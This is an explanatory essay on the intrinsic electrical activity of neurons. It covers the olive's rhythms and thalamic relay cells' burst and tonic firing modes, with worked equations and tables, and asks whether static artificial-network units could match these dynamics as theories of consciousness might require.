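# Intrinsic electrical activity of neurons, firing modes, and what they imply for conscious machines

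## How neurons produce electrical activity, and how artificial units differ

Neurons are the cells that carry electrical signals through the brain and nerves. A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. If these signals move its voltage far enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down its output fibre to the next cells. The units of artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, copy a simplified version of this process. Each adds up its inputs and turns the sum into an output. Many real neurons can also fire or oscillate without input because of the properties of their own membranes, and some switch from one firing pattern to another when their voltage changes. Several theories of consciousness, including one by the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, give this activity a central role. If one of them is right, it matters whether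 artificial units have anything comparable, and whether they would need to.

### Voltage, channels and the action potential

The fluid inside a neuron has more potassium and less sodium than the fluid outside, and molecular pumps in the membrane maintain the difference. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins with a pore that lets particular ions through. In a resting cell, most of the open channels pass potassium. As positively charged potassium ions drift out, they leave the inside negative, which pulls them back. At some voltage, this pull balances the outward drift and no net potassium current flows. This voltage is called the ion's reversal potential because the current changes direction there. Byrne's textbook chapter *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials* gives reversal potentials of about −75 mV for potassium and +55 mV for sodium. The voltage across the membrane, called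 the membrane potential, settles between these values because a little sodium leaks in. Byrne's example cell rests at −60 mV, and other kinds of neuron rest anywhere from −80 to −40 mV. A membrane is depolarised when it is less negative than at rest and hyperpolarised when it is more negative.

Most of cellular electrophysiology builds on one equation:

I = g(V − E)

Here I is the current carried by one kind of ion, V is the membrane potential and E is the ion's reversal potential. The conductance g measures how easily the ion crosses the membrane, which depends on how many of its channels are open. The University of St Andrews teaches the equation as a variant of Ohm's law, with the "driving force", V − E, in place of the voltage. For Byrne's cell at rest, the driving force is −60 − (−75) = +15 mV for potassium, which flows out, and −60 − 55 = −115 mV for sodium, which flows in. The driving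 force on sodium is nearly eight times as large, but the potassium conductance is larger by the same factor, so (leaving other ions aside) the two currents cancel and the voltage holds steady. If more sodium channels open, the balance shifts and the voltage rises towards +55 mV.

The climb takes time, since a membrane stores charge as a capacitor does. Izhikevich (2007), in *Dynamical Systems in Neuroscience*, writes the change as

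C dV/dt = injected current − sum of the ionic currents

where C is the capacitance and dV/dt the rate at which the voltage changes. With fixed conductances that would be nearly the whole story, and after any disturbance the voltage would slide back to rest. But the conductances themselves change with voltage and time.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how in 1952, using the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2022), in *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, retrace the method. Hodgkin and Huxley held the fibre at a chosen voltage and measured the current that flowed. When they stepped the voltage up, the sodium conductance rose quickly and then fell again, although the voltage had not moved. The potassium conductance rose after a delay and stayed up. To explain this they supposed that charged particles in the membrane act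 as gates, and they fitted the sodium current with

I = ḡ m³h (V − E)

where ḡ is the conductance with every gate open, m is the probability that an activation gate is open, and h is the same for the inactivation gate, which shuts the pore during a lasting depolarisation. They wrote only of currents and conductances. The idea of a channel protein came in the 1960s, and much later work found the gates to be more complicated than the two-position particles of 1952. The equations still describe the squid's action potential well.

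Each gate lags behind the voltage. In Izhikevich's notation,

dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τ(V)

so m moves towards a target value, m∞, which depends on the voltage, at a speed that τ controls. The inactivation variable h follows the same kind of rule. A channel with h near zero cannot open, however strong the stimulus, until h recovers. This recovery, de-inactivation, takes a few milliseconds in the sodium channels of nerve fibres. Some calcium channels stay inactivated even at the resting potential and recover only while the cell is hyperpolarised, a peculiarity on which the two firing modes of thalamic relay cells depend.

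These parts together produce the action potential, the pulse that a firing neuron sends. In *Ionic Mechanisms of Action Potentials*, Byrne starts with a cell at −60 mV and a stimulus that raises it to a threshold of about −45 mV. Some sodium channels open and sodium enters, which raises the voltage further and opens more of them. This feedback brings the voltage to about +40 mV in less than a millisecond. The sodium channels then inactivate while the slower potassium channels open, and both changes lower the voltage. Because potassium channels are also slow to close, the voltage dips below rest before it returns. For a short time afterwards, too few sodium channels have recovered for any stimulus to fire the cell again, so an input that has just triggered a pulse can fail to trigger another.

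### A relay, or a cell active by itself

Byrne's introductory chapter also contains a clear example of the picture of a neuron as a relay, which stays silent until it receives input, then adds up the input and passes on the result. In the 1930s H. K. Hartline recorded from the optic nerve of a horseshoe crab while flashing lights at its eye. Very dim light had no effect, and brighter light produced more frequent pulses. Injecting current into a neuron through an electrode has a similar effect. A stronger current makes the neuron fire faster, and the firing generally stops when the current does.

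In the first half of the twentieth century, many physiologists thought of behaviour in a similar way. Charles Sherrington traced movement to reflexes, in which a sensory signal enters the spinal cord and a command goes out to the muscles. On this view, walking is a chain of reflexes, with each movement producing the sensation that triggers the next.

Thomas Graham Brown, a fellow in Sherrington's laboratory at Liverpool, tested this in 1911. Calabrese and Marder (2026) describe the experiment in *Blue plaque review series*. Graham Brown cut the nerve roots that bring sensation from a cat's hindlimbs into the spinal cord. Only two hindlimb muscles still worked, a flexor and an extensor of one ankle, and their tendons pulled on levers that drew a trace on a turning drum. He then cut through the spinal cord just above the part that serves the hindlimbs. The ankle flexed, and then the two muscles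 began to contract in alternation, almost exactly as they do in a stepping cat with its sensory nerves intact. No sensation from the moving limb could have reached the cord. Graham Brown concluded that the rhythm came from "phasic changes innate in the local centres", and that sensation only adjusts it, for instance to rough ground.

The finding had little effect for half a century. Sherrington did not champion it, and Graham Brown's long review of the subject appeared in a German journal during the First World War. Opinion turned after 1961, when Donald Wilson set out to show that locusts need sensation from their wings to beat them in a coordinated rhythm. He found that locusts deprived of all such sensation still kept a coordinated rhythm, though a slower one.

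Graham Brown's 1911 experiment says less about single neurons than later accounts sometimes suggest. Llinás (2014), in *Intrinsic electrical properties of mammalian neurons and CNS function*, names him as the first to propose a role for intrinsic activity in movement. But the activity in that experiment was intrinsic to the spinal cord, which contains a great many cells. Graham Brown explained it with a circuit of two "half-centres" that inhibit each other. One is active until it fatigues or the other rebounds from inhibition, and then they switch. Calabrese and Marder point out that he argued against either half-centre being rhythmic by itself. Later research found more than one arrangement. A neuron that fires in bursts drives one of the stomach rhythms of crabs and lobsters, while the leech's heartbeat depends on pairs of neurons that inhibit each other.

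Researchers studied single cells in the mammalian brain by placing electrodes inside them, especially in the slice recordings of the 1970s and 1980s. A slice of brain kept alive in a dish has lost most of its outside connections. The experimenter can set a cell's voltage directly and add drugs that block one kind of channel. Llinás and Mutsuyuki Sugimori did this with Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum. Tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, abolished the fast action potentials and left slow calcium spikes that arise in the cell's branches. Cobalt, which blocks calcium channels, left the fast spikes and a slower rise in voltage beneath them. Another sodium current, which hardly inactivates, could keep the cell depolarised for tens or hundreds of milliseconds once triggered. The cell's output therefore depended on its own channels as well as on the stimulus.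 Researchers also studied cells in the thalamus and in the inferior olive, whose neurons keep a rhythm without input.

Llinás calls this capacity "intrinsic electroresponsiveness", meaning a neuron's ability, through its own channels, to shape inputs and to fire or oscillate without synaptic input. The oscillations may be subthreshold, or too small to trigger an action potential. Llinás concludes that types of neuron "are not interchangeable". If an olive cell replaced a thalamic cell, with the same connections and chemical output, the circuit would work differently. The recordings support this well, since the two kinds of cell respond so differently to the same current. Llinás also infers that sensory input is only a small modulating part of the brain's overall activity. This is a bigger step, because slice recordings can show what a cell is able to do when cut off from most of the brain,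 but not how much of the activity in an intact, waking brain starts that way.

### Static units and units with state

The standard artificial unit is the relay picture in its barest form. Its output is

y = f(w·x + b)

where x is the list of inputs, w a list of weights (one for each input) and b a constant called the bias. The expression w·x means: multiply each input by its weight and add up the results. The function f is the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a unit with weights 1.5 and −0.5 and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the output is 1. Inputs of 1 and 3 give −0.5, so the output is 0. These answers are the same on the first presentation and on the thousandth, whatever came in between. An activation function of this kind is static: the output depends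 only on the present summed input, and the unit has no memory of its own.

Now suppose the unit keeps a running value s. At each step it halves the old s, adds the new sum, and outputs the new s. A steady sum of 1 then produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and when the input stops, the output fades over several steps. Here s is a state variable, a quantity that the unit carries from one moment to the next and that affects its response. A neuron has many state variables. In the squid's nerve fibre, they are the voltage and the gating variables, including m and h.

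Neuroscientists also use the name "activation function" for the curve m∞(V) of a channel. It has the same S shape as some activation functions in artificial networks, but it gives only the value towards which the gate is moving. The output of a static unit takes the value on its curve immediately, while a gate takes time to approach its value. Much of a neuron's behaviour over time comes from different gates responding at different speeds.

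A unit can have state and still need input to be active. The unit with the running value s becomes inactive when its input stops, and the squid's fibre, despite its gates, normally rests until something stimulates it. A sustained rhythm requires at least two interacting quantities, because a single quantity that changes smoothly under a fixed rule can settle down or diverge but cannot keep rising and falling. In a neuron, for example, the voltage can open a slow gate that then drives the voltage back. The two quantities can also belong to different cells. A network of static units can have state too if their outputs return to them as inputs, because the loop preserves the effects of earlier activity.

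### What a theory might require

Suppose, then, that a theory of consciousness gives intrinsic activity an essential role. It could be asking for any of three things.

Consciousness might require the ion channels themselves. In that case, no digital computer would be conscious, even if it perfectly simulated every channel gate, and the choice of activation function would not matter.

It might instead require equivalent dynamics in each unit, meaning that the unit's state changes over time by the same relevant laws as the neuron's, whatever the unit is made of. A ReLU unit doesn't meet this requirement, but a unit in software or on a chip with state variables that play the parts of V, m and h could. The requirement would also have to specify a functional grain, which is the level of detail at which two systems count as doing the same thing. For example, a theory based on a rhythm of ten cycles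 a second may not require the exact shape of each spike to match.

The weakest requirement is that equivalent dynamics occur somewhere in the system. Static units could then be enough if their connections produced the right activity, much as Graham Brown's half-centres together produce a rhythm that neither produces alone. This requirement is not sharply separate from the previous one, because several static units in a loop can approximate the behaviour of one neuron. Whether such a loop also meets the previous requirement depends largely on what the theory counts as a unit.

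Computational functionalism is the view that the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness. If this is right, a neuron's ion channels matter only for what they contribute to that organisation, and a machine with the same organisation would also be conscious.

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on biological properties of nervous systems that ordinary computers lack. It does not specify which properties these are, and ion channels are only one candidate.

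A functionalist could accept that consciousness requires dynamics equivalent to the brain's, in each unit or in the whole system, as long as those dynamics count as part of the computation. But a functionalist has to reject the claim that consciousness requires the ion channels themselves. A biological naturalist might grant that a machine reproduces every rhythm of the brain and still deny that it is conscious.

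## The inferior olive cell, which keeps a rhythm without input

Graham Brown's stepping rhythm came from a circuit, and physiologists long looked for the source of other rhythms in the connections between cells. Llinás gives the example of researchers who, in 1973, found rhythmic firing in the neurons that control the tongue and attributed it to the cells' inputs. Work on the inferior olive, a cluster of cells low in the brainstem, gave physiologists a reason to look inside the cell as well.

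Olive cells send fibres called climbing fibres to the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Most Purkinje cells in rodents receive only one climbing fibre, but it makes so many contacts that every action potential from the olive reliably sets off a distinctive response, the complex spike (Goldstein, Brown and Raman, 2026, *Representations of Subsecond Duration-Based Timing by Complex Spike Synchrony in Cerebellar Purkinje Neurons*). Researchers can therefore follow the olive's output in an awake animal by recording complex spikes in the cerebellum. To find out how olive cells produce that output, they had to put electrodes inside them.

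### One cycle of firing

In *Electrophysiology of mammalian inferior olivary neurones in vitro*, Llinás and Yarom (1981) recorded from 185 olive cells in slices of guinea-pig brainstem. A brief stimulus produced a fast spike and then a slower depolarisation of about 49 mV. The voltage then dropped to about 12 mV below rest for up to 250 ms before rebounding upwards.

As in Purkinje cells, tetrodotoxin and cobalt showed which channels produce each part of the sequence. Tetrodotoxin abolished only the fast sodium spike. Cobalt, which blocks calcium channels, abolished both the slow depolarisation and the long after-hyperpolarisation. The slow depolarisation is therefore a calcium spike. Cobalt also abolished the after-hyperpolarisation because the potassium channels that produce it open only when calcium has entered the cell.

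The rebound comes from a second kind of calcium channel, the T-type, which is inactivated at the cell's resting potential of −65 mV. In a companion paper, *Properties and distribution of ionic conductances generating electroresponsiveness*, Llinás and Yarom measured how much hyperpolarisation restores these channels. A low-threshold spike first appeared at about −70 mV and rose most steeply beyond −85 mV. An after-hyperpolarisation of 12 mV takes the cell to about −77 mV, well within that range, so the cell's own firing restores the channels it needs to fire again.

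One full cycle goes like this:

1. A sodium spike starts in the cell body.
2. It triggers a calcium spike in the dendrites, the branches on which most inputs arrive. This keeps the voltage up for 10 to 15 ms.
3. The calcium opens potassium channels, and the voltage falls below rest. The cell stops firing.
4. While the voltage is low, the T-type channels de-inactivate.
5. As the voltage climbs back towards rest, these channels open and produce a low-threshold spike. If that reaches the threshold for a sodium spike, the cycle starts again.

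After the first spike, the cycle can continue without input. The long after-hyperpolarisation takes up 250 ms of the 265 ms cycle, so it largely determines the rate, which is just under four cycles a second. In bursts that Llinás and Yarom recorded, though, the dendritic calcium spike became shorter with each cycle, until a rebound failed to trigger a sodium spike and the burst ended.

The pace also depends on the cell's voltage. In *Oscillatory properties of guinea‐pig inferior olivary neurones and their pharmacological modulation* (1986), Llinás and Yarom describe injecting currents that rose and fell between 1 and 20 times a second. Cells held depolarised, above −50 mV, had a preferred firing frequency of 3 to 6 Hz, while those held below −75 mV had one of 9 to 12 Hz. Llinás proposes that the dendritic channels, with their long after-hyperpolarisation, dominate in a depolarised cell, and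 the channels of the cell body dominate in a hyperpolarised one. However, a preferred frequency under a driving current is weaker evidence than a rhythm the cell keeps up unaided, which turned out to be harder to interpret.

### Cell or network

In about 10% of the 1986 experiments, the membrane potential oscillated spontaneously below spike threshold, in smooth waves of 5 to 10 mV at 4 to 6 Hz. The oscillations continued in tetrodotoxin but stopped when Llinás and Yarom blocked the calcium current or removed calcium from the bath.

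There is a good argument that the cells themselves generate such a rhythm. Cells in a slice could still drive each other through synapses after outside input is cut off, but this normally requires action potentials, which tetrodotoxin blocks. Any rhythm that remains should come from each cell's own channels.

But olive cells also have gap junctions, channels that join the inside of one cell directly to the inside of the next. Current passes through them without any action potential, so tetrodotoxin doesn't isolate the cells. Llinás and Yarom had already found this coupling in 1981, and in 1986 they reported two further signs of it. All the cells they tested in a slice oscillated in step, and stimulating the whole slice disturbed the rhythm, while activating any single cell through its electrode did not. They concluded that the oscillations belonged to "neuronal ensembles comprised of a large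 number of coupled elements". Llinás's later review cites the same work as showing that the rhythm is intrinsic to the olive cell, which goes further than that conclusion.

The coupling between two cells is mostly weak. In *Electrotonic coupling in the inferior olivary nucleus revealed by simultaneous double patch recordings*, Devor and Yarom (2002) found coupling in half of the pairs they tested. A 10 mV change in one coupled cell changed the voltage of the other by 0.02 to 1.7 mV. But an olive cell is coupled to several others, and their effects add up.

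To test whether the rhythm depends on gap junctions, Long, Deans and colleagues (2002), in *Rhythmicity without Synchrony in the Electrically Uncoupled Inferior Olive*, used mice that lack connexin36, the protein that forms most gap junctions between neurons. Coupling in these mice was rare and weak. The cells still oscillated, even in tetrodotoxin, with about the same frequency and amplitude as normal cells, but they were no longer synchronized. Long and colleagues concluded that a single olive cell can generate the rhythm and that coupling only synchronizes the cells.

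These mice grow up without the protein, though, and De Zeeuw, Chorev and colleagues (2003) found in *Deformation of Network Connectivity in the Inferior Olive of Connexin 36-Deficient Mice* that their neurons adapt. The calcium current in the mutant cells was about a third larger than normal, and their membranes leaked less. A mutant cell was silent at rest, began to oscillate when the experimenters hyperpolarised it by about 8 mV, and stopped when they hyperpolarised it much further. Normal cells that oscillated kept doing so at every voltage the experimenters tried. This makes sense if a normal cell's rhythm comes largely from its neighbours, since an electrode in one cell hardly changes the voltage of the others.

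De Zeeuw and colleagues then used a computer to inject into normal cells the current that extra calcium channels would have carried, and to cancel some of the leak current. The cells began to respond to hyperpolarisation as mutant cells do. But a full response took far more added calcium conductance than the difference they had measured between normal and mutant cells. Less was needed when they also shifted the voltage at which the simulated channels opened.

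Placantonakis, Bukovsky and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous electrical oscillations emerge from a coupled network*, worked with adult rats to avoid the problem of development. They used a virus to deliver a faulty version of connexin36, which kept the normal protein from reaching its place in the dendrites. The uncoupled cells oscillated only occasionally, never for more than 3 seconds, and their waves were 69% slower and 71% smaller than normal. A drug that blocks gap junctions had the same effect. A lasting rhythm required coupling between cells within 40 μm of each other. This is the best evidence on the question, and it shows that single olive cells are, in the paper's words, "weak and episodic" oscillators.

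*Oscillatory activity, phase differences, and phase resetting in the inferior olivary nucleus* (Lefler, Torben-Nielsen and Yarom, 2013) presents a model of how coupling could create a rhythm that neither cell has alone. Each model cell has only a leak and a low-threshold calcium conductance, and it oscillates only if the two are in the right proportion. When two silent cells that miss this proportion in different directions are connected, current flowing between them makes them behave roughly like one cell with average properties, and both oscillate if that average is in the right range. In brain slices, Lefler and colleagues found oscillations in 75 of 194 cells.

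The cells' channels make the rhythm possible, and in a normal olive a small group of coupled cells sustains it. A theory of consciousness might require the right dynamics in every unit. If it counted single neurons as the units and required a lasting rhythm from each, many olive cells would not meet that requirement on their own.

### Phase reset

According to Llinás, an input strong enough to make olive cells fire also restarts their oscillation at a fixed phase, or point in its cycle, no matter when the input arrives.

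Suppose a cell oscillates with a period of 200 ms and peaks at 0, 200 and 400 ms. In one trial a brief input arrives at 50 ms, in another at 150 ms. If the cell simply added the input to its output, there would be an extra bump at that moment and the peaks would continue on schedule. If the input resets the rhythm so that the next peak comes one full period later, all the later peaks move:

| Input arrives | Next peaks if the input is added | Next peaks after a reset |
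|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 200, 400, 600 ms | 250, 450, 650 ms |
| 150 ms | 200, 400, 600 ms | 350, 550, 750 ms |

When an input resets the rhythm, the timing of each later peak depends on when the input came, so the phase acts as a memory for as long as the rhythm lasts. An input that only adds a bump to the rhythm leaves no trace once the bump is over. A single static unit has no phase to reset, so it has no comparable memory, although a loop of such units could have a phase.

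Lefler and colleagues measured resets of the rhythm in slices of mouse olive, using light to activate the incoming fibres. They plotted the time from the stimulus to the next peak against the time from the previous peak to the stimulus. After a full reset, the time to the next peak is always the same. Without a reset, it shrinks as the stimulus comes later, from 150 ms to 50 ms in the example. Lighting a large area of the slice gave a full reset, and lighting one small corner gave none. With light on a third area, the result depended on the phase at which the stimulus arrived. *How inhibitory and excitatory inputs gate output of the inferior olive* reports that inhibition from the cerebellar nuclei reset the rhythm to its trough. Excitation strong enough to fire the cell reset it to its peak, though less firmly, and weaker excitation had even less effect. Llinás's description therefore fits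 strong inputs that reach many cells, but not every input to the olive.

The phase of the oscillation can also change how an olive cell responds to its next input. *Encoding of Oscillations by Axonal Bursts in Inferior Olive Neurons* describes experiments in which researchers imposed a 5 Hz oscillation on olive cells in slices and stimulated the same synapses at different moments. One cell fired about two spikes per stimulus without the oscillation, but from zero to three with it, depending on the phase. Bazzigaluppi, De Gruijl and colleagues (2012) looked for this link between phase and spike count in living mice and did not find it, as they report in *Olivary subthreshold oscillations and burst activity revisited*.

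### What the rhythm does for movement

Llinás links the faster olive rhythm to a rhythm of about 10 Hz in movement control, and suggests that phase reset helps an animal recover quickly when it stumbles. Lefler and colleagues describe the olive as a "master clock" for the cerebellum. A single 10 Hz oscillator can't mark intervals shorter than 100 ms, but cells that keep the same rhythm slightly out of step could. Lefler and colleagues recorded one pair of cells with a period of 370 ms and a steady offset of about 33 ms.

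Damage to the olive causes severe problems with movement, but it provides little evidence about the rhythm because it also removes everything else the cells do. Mice without connexin36 allow a narrower test, because their olive cells oscillate out of step with each other. De Zeeuw and colleagues describe these mice's walking and reflex eye movements as relatively unaffected. Long and colleagues found that harmaline, a drug that causes tremor and is thought to act by promoting the olive's rhythm, made them shake as much as normal mice. But a review, *On the Diverse Functions of Electrical Synapses*, links the loss of coupling to impaired motor learning. Synchrony in the olive may therefore matter more for learning movements than for carrying out familiar ones.

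The olive also probably does not keep regular time in an awake animal. In *Quasiperiodic rhythms of the inferior olive*, Negrello, Warnaar and colleagues (2019) combined recordings from awake mice with a large computer model and concluded that any subthreshold oscillations in the waking state would be short-lived and variable in period. The olive's output can still carry information about time. Goldstein and colleagues blew puffs of air at the whiskers of awake mice and watched complex spikes in thousands of Purkinje cells. With 300 ms between puffs, the chance that a cell responded at the peak of the population's response was 0.16, rising to 0.24 at 500 ms and 0.39 at 700 ms. The overall firing rate hardly changed, so the interval mainly affected how many cells fired together.

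All of these proposals concern movement and its timing. Few theories of consciousness give the olive any part in experience, and Llinás, who gives intrinsic activity a large role in the brain, looks for cognition in the gamma-band activity of the thalamus and cortex instead. On theories like these, an intrinsic rhythm can't be sufficient for consciousness, or the olive would be conscious too, so they need some further condition, such as a particular frequency or pattern of connections. An engineer could give an artificial unit rebound firing and a phase that inputs can reset, but on these theories that alone would not make the machine conscious. Someone could reply that the olive does have experiences of its own. Electrical recordings could not refute that, but it is a lot to accept in order to keep rhythm as a sufficient condition.

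## The thalamic relay cell and its two firing modes

The relay cells of the thalamus matter more to theories of consciousness than the inferior olive, which mainly serves movement, because they lie on the route to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The human thalamus has two halves, each about the size of a walnut, near the centre of the brain. Signals from the eye go first to relay cells in a thalamic region called the lateral geniculate nucleus, and these cells send them on to the visual cortex. Sherman (2006), in *Thalamus*, describes the thalamus as the final bottleneck before the cortex, so a change in how relay cells fire can alter most of what arrives there. Relay cells change how they fire, and the change depends on their own ion channels.

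### One pulse, three responses

Llinás and Jahnsen first reported the two firing modes in 1982, from recordings in slices of guinea-pig brain. In a fuller study, *Electrophysiological properties of guinea-pig thalamic neurones* (Jahnsen and Llinás, 1984), they kept the slices at 37 °C and placed fine electrodes inside single cells. They recorded from 650 cells in all regions of the thalamus and based their results on the 229 that gave stable recordings. In 34 cells that they analysed in detail, the resting potential averaged −64 mV, with a standard deviation of 5 mV.

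The clearest demonstration, which Llinás illustrates, repeats the same pulse of depolarising current from different starting voltages. From about the resting potential, the pulse raises the voltage a little and the cell does not fire. If a steady background current has already depolarised the cell, the pulse produces a regular train of single action potentials, which is the tonic mode. If the background current has hyperpolarised the cell, the pulse sets off a slow, roughly triangular rise in voltage with a rapid group of action potentials on top, which is the burst mode. The slow rise is a low-threshold spike like the one in the olive. It is all-or-none, and repeated bursts look almost identical. The cell can also burst without a depolarising pulse, as a rebound when a period of hyperpolarisation ends.

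In the 1984 recordings, all but two of the stable cells burst when stimulated at membrane potentials below about −60 mV and fired tonically when stimulated above that. The low-threshold spike never appeared above −55 mV. It grew as the starting voltage fell and reached full size below −70 mV.

Some relay cells at rest fire in response to a small pulse. *Optogenetic activation of nigral inhibitory inputs to motor thalamus in the mouse* describes seven cells from the mouse's motor thalamus that rested at about −67 mV, and a small pulse triggered a burst in all seven. A difference of 3 mV in average resting potential can matter because the T-type calcium channel is very sensitive to voltage in this range.

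### How the T-type channel switches the mode

Like a sodium channel, a T-type channel passes ions only when its activation and inactivation gates are both open, but it works at lower voltages and more slowly. Depolarisation opens the activation gate within a few milliseconds and closes the inactivation gate over tens of milliseconds. Only hyperpolarisation reopens the inactivation gate.

When a relay cell has been at −55 mV for some time, the inactivation gates of nearly all its T-type calcium channels are shut. The channels are then inactivated, and further depolarisation cannot open them. If the voltage falls to −80 mV, the inactivation gates open over the next hundred milliseconds or more, while the activation gates stay closed. No calcium flows yet, but the channels are de-inactivated, and a modest depolarisation is enough to open their activation gates. Calcium then enters and raises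 the voltage, which opens more T-type channels, and this feedback produces the low-threshold spike. Within tens of milliseconds the inactivation gates close again and the calcium current stops. The channels need another period of hyperpolarisation before they can reopen.

Sherman notes that relay cells have no T-type channels in their axons, the output fibres. The low-threshold spike therefore stays in the cell body and dendrites, and only the fast action potentials it triggers reach the cortex.

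The current through the channels follows the pattern of Hodgkin and Huxley's sodium equation. Destexhe, Bal and colleagues (1996), in *Ionic Mechanisms Underlying Synchronized Oscillations and Propagating Waves*, use the form

I = g m² h (V − E)

where g is the conductance with every gate open, m describes the activation gates and h is the share of channels whose inactivation gate is open. The exponent on m comes from fitting measured currents, and it varies a little between studies. Coulter, Huguenard and Prince (1989), in *Calcium Currents in Rat Thalamocortical Relay Neurones*, got the best fit with m³.

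To see why the modes switch, one needs the value that h reaches when the cell stays at a given voltage. Amarillo, Mato and Nadal (2015), in *Analysis of the role of the low threshold currents IT and Ih*, use this curve in a model relay cell:

h∞(V) = 1 / (1 + exp[(V + 75) / 4])

Half the channels are ready at −75 mV, and the 4 sets how steeply the curve falls as the voltage rises. At −65 mV, the bracket is 10/4 = 2.5 and exp(2.5) is about 12.2, so h is 1/13.2, or 7.6%.

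At −55 mV, the activation curve gives m = 0.42, so m² = 0.18. In the model, the activation gates settle in about 3 ms at that voltage, while the inactivation gates take about 23 ms. Just after a sudden rise to −55 mV, h therefore still has nearly the value it had before the rise. Multiplying that value by 0.18 gives the share of channels that open.

| Voltage at which the cell was held | Channels ready (h) | Channels open just after a jump to −55 mV (m²h) | h with the half-point at −81 mV | h on the curve of Coulter and colleagues |
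|---|---|---|---|---|
| −55 mV | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| −65 mV | 7.6% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| −75 mV | 50% | 8.8% | 18% | 21% |
| −85 mV | 92% | 16% | 73% | 56% |

At the same voltage, a cell that came from −85 mV opens about 140 times as many T-type channels as one that has stayed at −55 mV. The last two columns show how much the numbers depend on the choice of curve. Amarillo and colleagues also ran their model with a half-point of −81 mV, and Coulter and colleagues measured a half-point of −83.5 mV, with a gentler slope. On all three curves, hardly any channels are ready at −55 mV and most are ready at −85 mV.

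The steepness of the model's curve also explains why some cells burst from rest. Resting potentials within one standard deviation of the guinea-pig average range from −69 to −59 mV. On the curve, 18% of the channels are ready at −69 mV and 1.8% at −59 mV, so cells that an experimenter would describe as resting normally can differ tenfold in the share of channels that are ready.

Recovery takes time as well as hyperpolarisation. Jahnsen and Llinás found that a cell could not produce a second low-threshold spike for about 170 ms after the first, and Llinás's later review gives 170 to 200 ms. The model behaves similarly. At −85 mV its inactivation gates have a time constant of 94 ms, so a cell that starts with almost no channels ready has

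h = 0.92 × (1 − exp(−t / 94))

after t milliseconds. This gives 38% after 50 ms, 60% after 100 ms and 81% after 200 ms. A dip of 5 ms would restore only about 5%. An input has to keep the cell hyperpolarised for a substantial part of a second before the cell changes mode.

### Whether the T current is enough

Early experiments had shown that the low-threshold spike needs calcium. It vanished when Jahnsen and Llinás removed calcium from the bath or blocked calcium channels, and it persisted in tetrodotoxin. But relay cells have several kinds of calcium channel, and these experiments did not show which kind produces the spike.

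Coulter and colleagues used an enzyme to separate relay cells from the brains of young rats, then held each cell at chosen voltages, as Hodgkin and Huxley had done with the squid's nerve fibre. Small voltage steps up from −100 mV produced a calcium current that died away completely within 200 ms. Steps beyond about −40 mV added a second current that lasted as long as the step. The largest transient current averaged 350 pA across 49 cells.

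They argued from these measurements that the T current is both sufficient and necessary for the low-threshold spike. The spike peaks at about −35 mV, and up to that voltage the T current is almost the only calcium current. They estimated that at body temperature it inactivates with a time constant of 6 to 15 ms, fast enough to end the spike without potassium channels. The most likely alternative was another calcium current that inactivates. Half of its channels are ready to open at −70 mV, so it would need less hyperpolarisation than the low-threshold spike does, and it begins to flow only above −30 mV, which the spike does not reach.

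This is an inference from the timing and voltage range of the currents, and the cells had lost most of their dendrites. Later genetic work tested more directly whether the low-threshold spike requires T-type channels. Amarillo and colleagues cite work on mice without Cav3.1, the main T-type channel in relay cells, in which the spike disappears.

The T current can trigger a rebound spike by itself, but the spike needs potassium currents to have its normal size and shape. In *A Model of the Electrophysiological Properties of Thalamocortical Relay Neurons*, McCormick and Huguenard (1992) built a model cell with only leak currents, which flow through channels that are open at rest, and then added the T current. The cell produced a rebound spike after hyperpolarisation, but the spike reached 0 mV, far higher than in a real relay cell.

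According to Coulter and colleagues' curve, more T-type channels should become ready all the way down to −100 mV, but the low-threshold spike stops growing at about −75 mV. They suggest that strong hyperpolarisation also brings in currents that oppose the spike.

### The other currents and the rhythms they make

McCormick and Huguenard tested the other currents in the same way, adding each to the bare model cell and injecting pulses of 1 nA in both directions.

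When a pulse hyperpolarised the cell, the voltage first dropped and then sagged back part of the way towards rest, because hyperpolarisation slowly opens the channels that carry the h-current. Sodium and potassium both pass through these channels, so the current's reversal potential lies well above rest, at −43 mV in the model of Amarillo and colleagues. At −80 mV the driving force is −80 − (−43) = −37 mV, so the current flows inwards and depolarises the cell.

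Llinás's 2014 review mistakenly calls the h-current a potassium conductance. In the same model, potassium's reversal potential is −100 mV, so a potassium current at −80 mV would have a driving force of +20 mV, and opening the channels would hyperpolarise the cell further. The review attributes the rebound partly to this supposed potassium conductance shutting down. The error is easy to miss because closing potassium channels would also raise the voltage. The voltage actually rises because channels that pass both sodium and potassium open, so a model that gives the h-current potassium's reversal potential will behave incorrectly.

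Relay cells also have a persistent sodium current like that of Purkinje cells. Adding this current to the bare model strengthened the response to depolarising pulses and kept the model cell depolarised after the pulse ended. Jahnsen and Llinás had seen similar plateaus in real cells above −55 mV, with repeated action potentials on top of them.

The A-type potassium current activates on depolarisation and then inactivates. In the model, it delayed the response to a depolarising pulse and slowed the climb from one action potential to the next. The model cell fired faster when McCormick and Huguenard removed the current. Llinás reports that in real cells it also slows the return to baseline after hyperpolarisation.

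The calcium-activated potassium current opens when calcium enters through high-threshold channels, which need much more depolarisation to open than T-type channels do. In the full model, this current was mainly responsible for ending each fast action potential. McCormick and Huguenard took their description of it from bullfrog nerve cells because they lacked measurements from the thalamus, so its exact contribution is uncertain. They also found that weakening one potassium current let the cell depolarise further, which made the others stronger. A drug that blocks one type of potassium channel may therefore have little effect on the voltage, even if that channel normally carries a large current.

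Llinás uses these currents to explain two rhythms. Near −55 mV, an action potential opens potassium channels, including the calcium-activated ones, and the voltage dips for about 70 ms. The persistent sodium current then slowly raises the voltage back to threshold. If this takes another 30 ms, the cell fires every 100 ms, or at 10 Hz. The T-type channels contribute little to this rhythm. The dip of about 12 mV takes the cell from −55 mV to −67 mV, and even if the cell stayed there, only 12% of its T-type channels would be ready to open, according to the model's curve.

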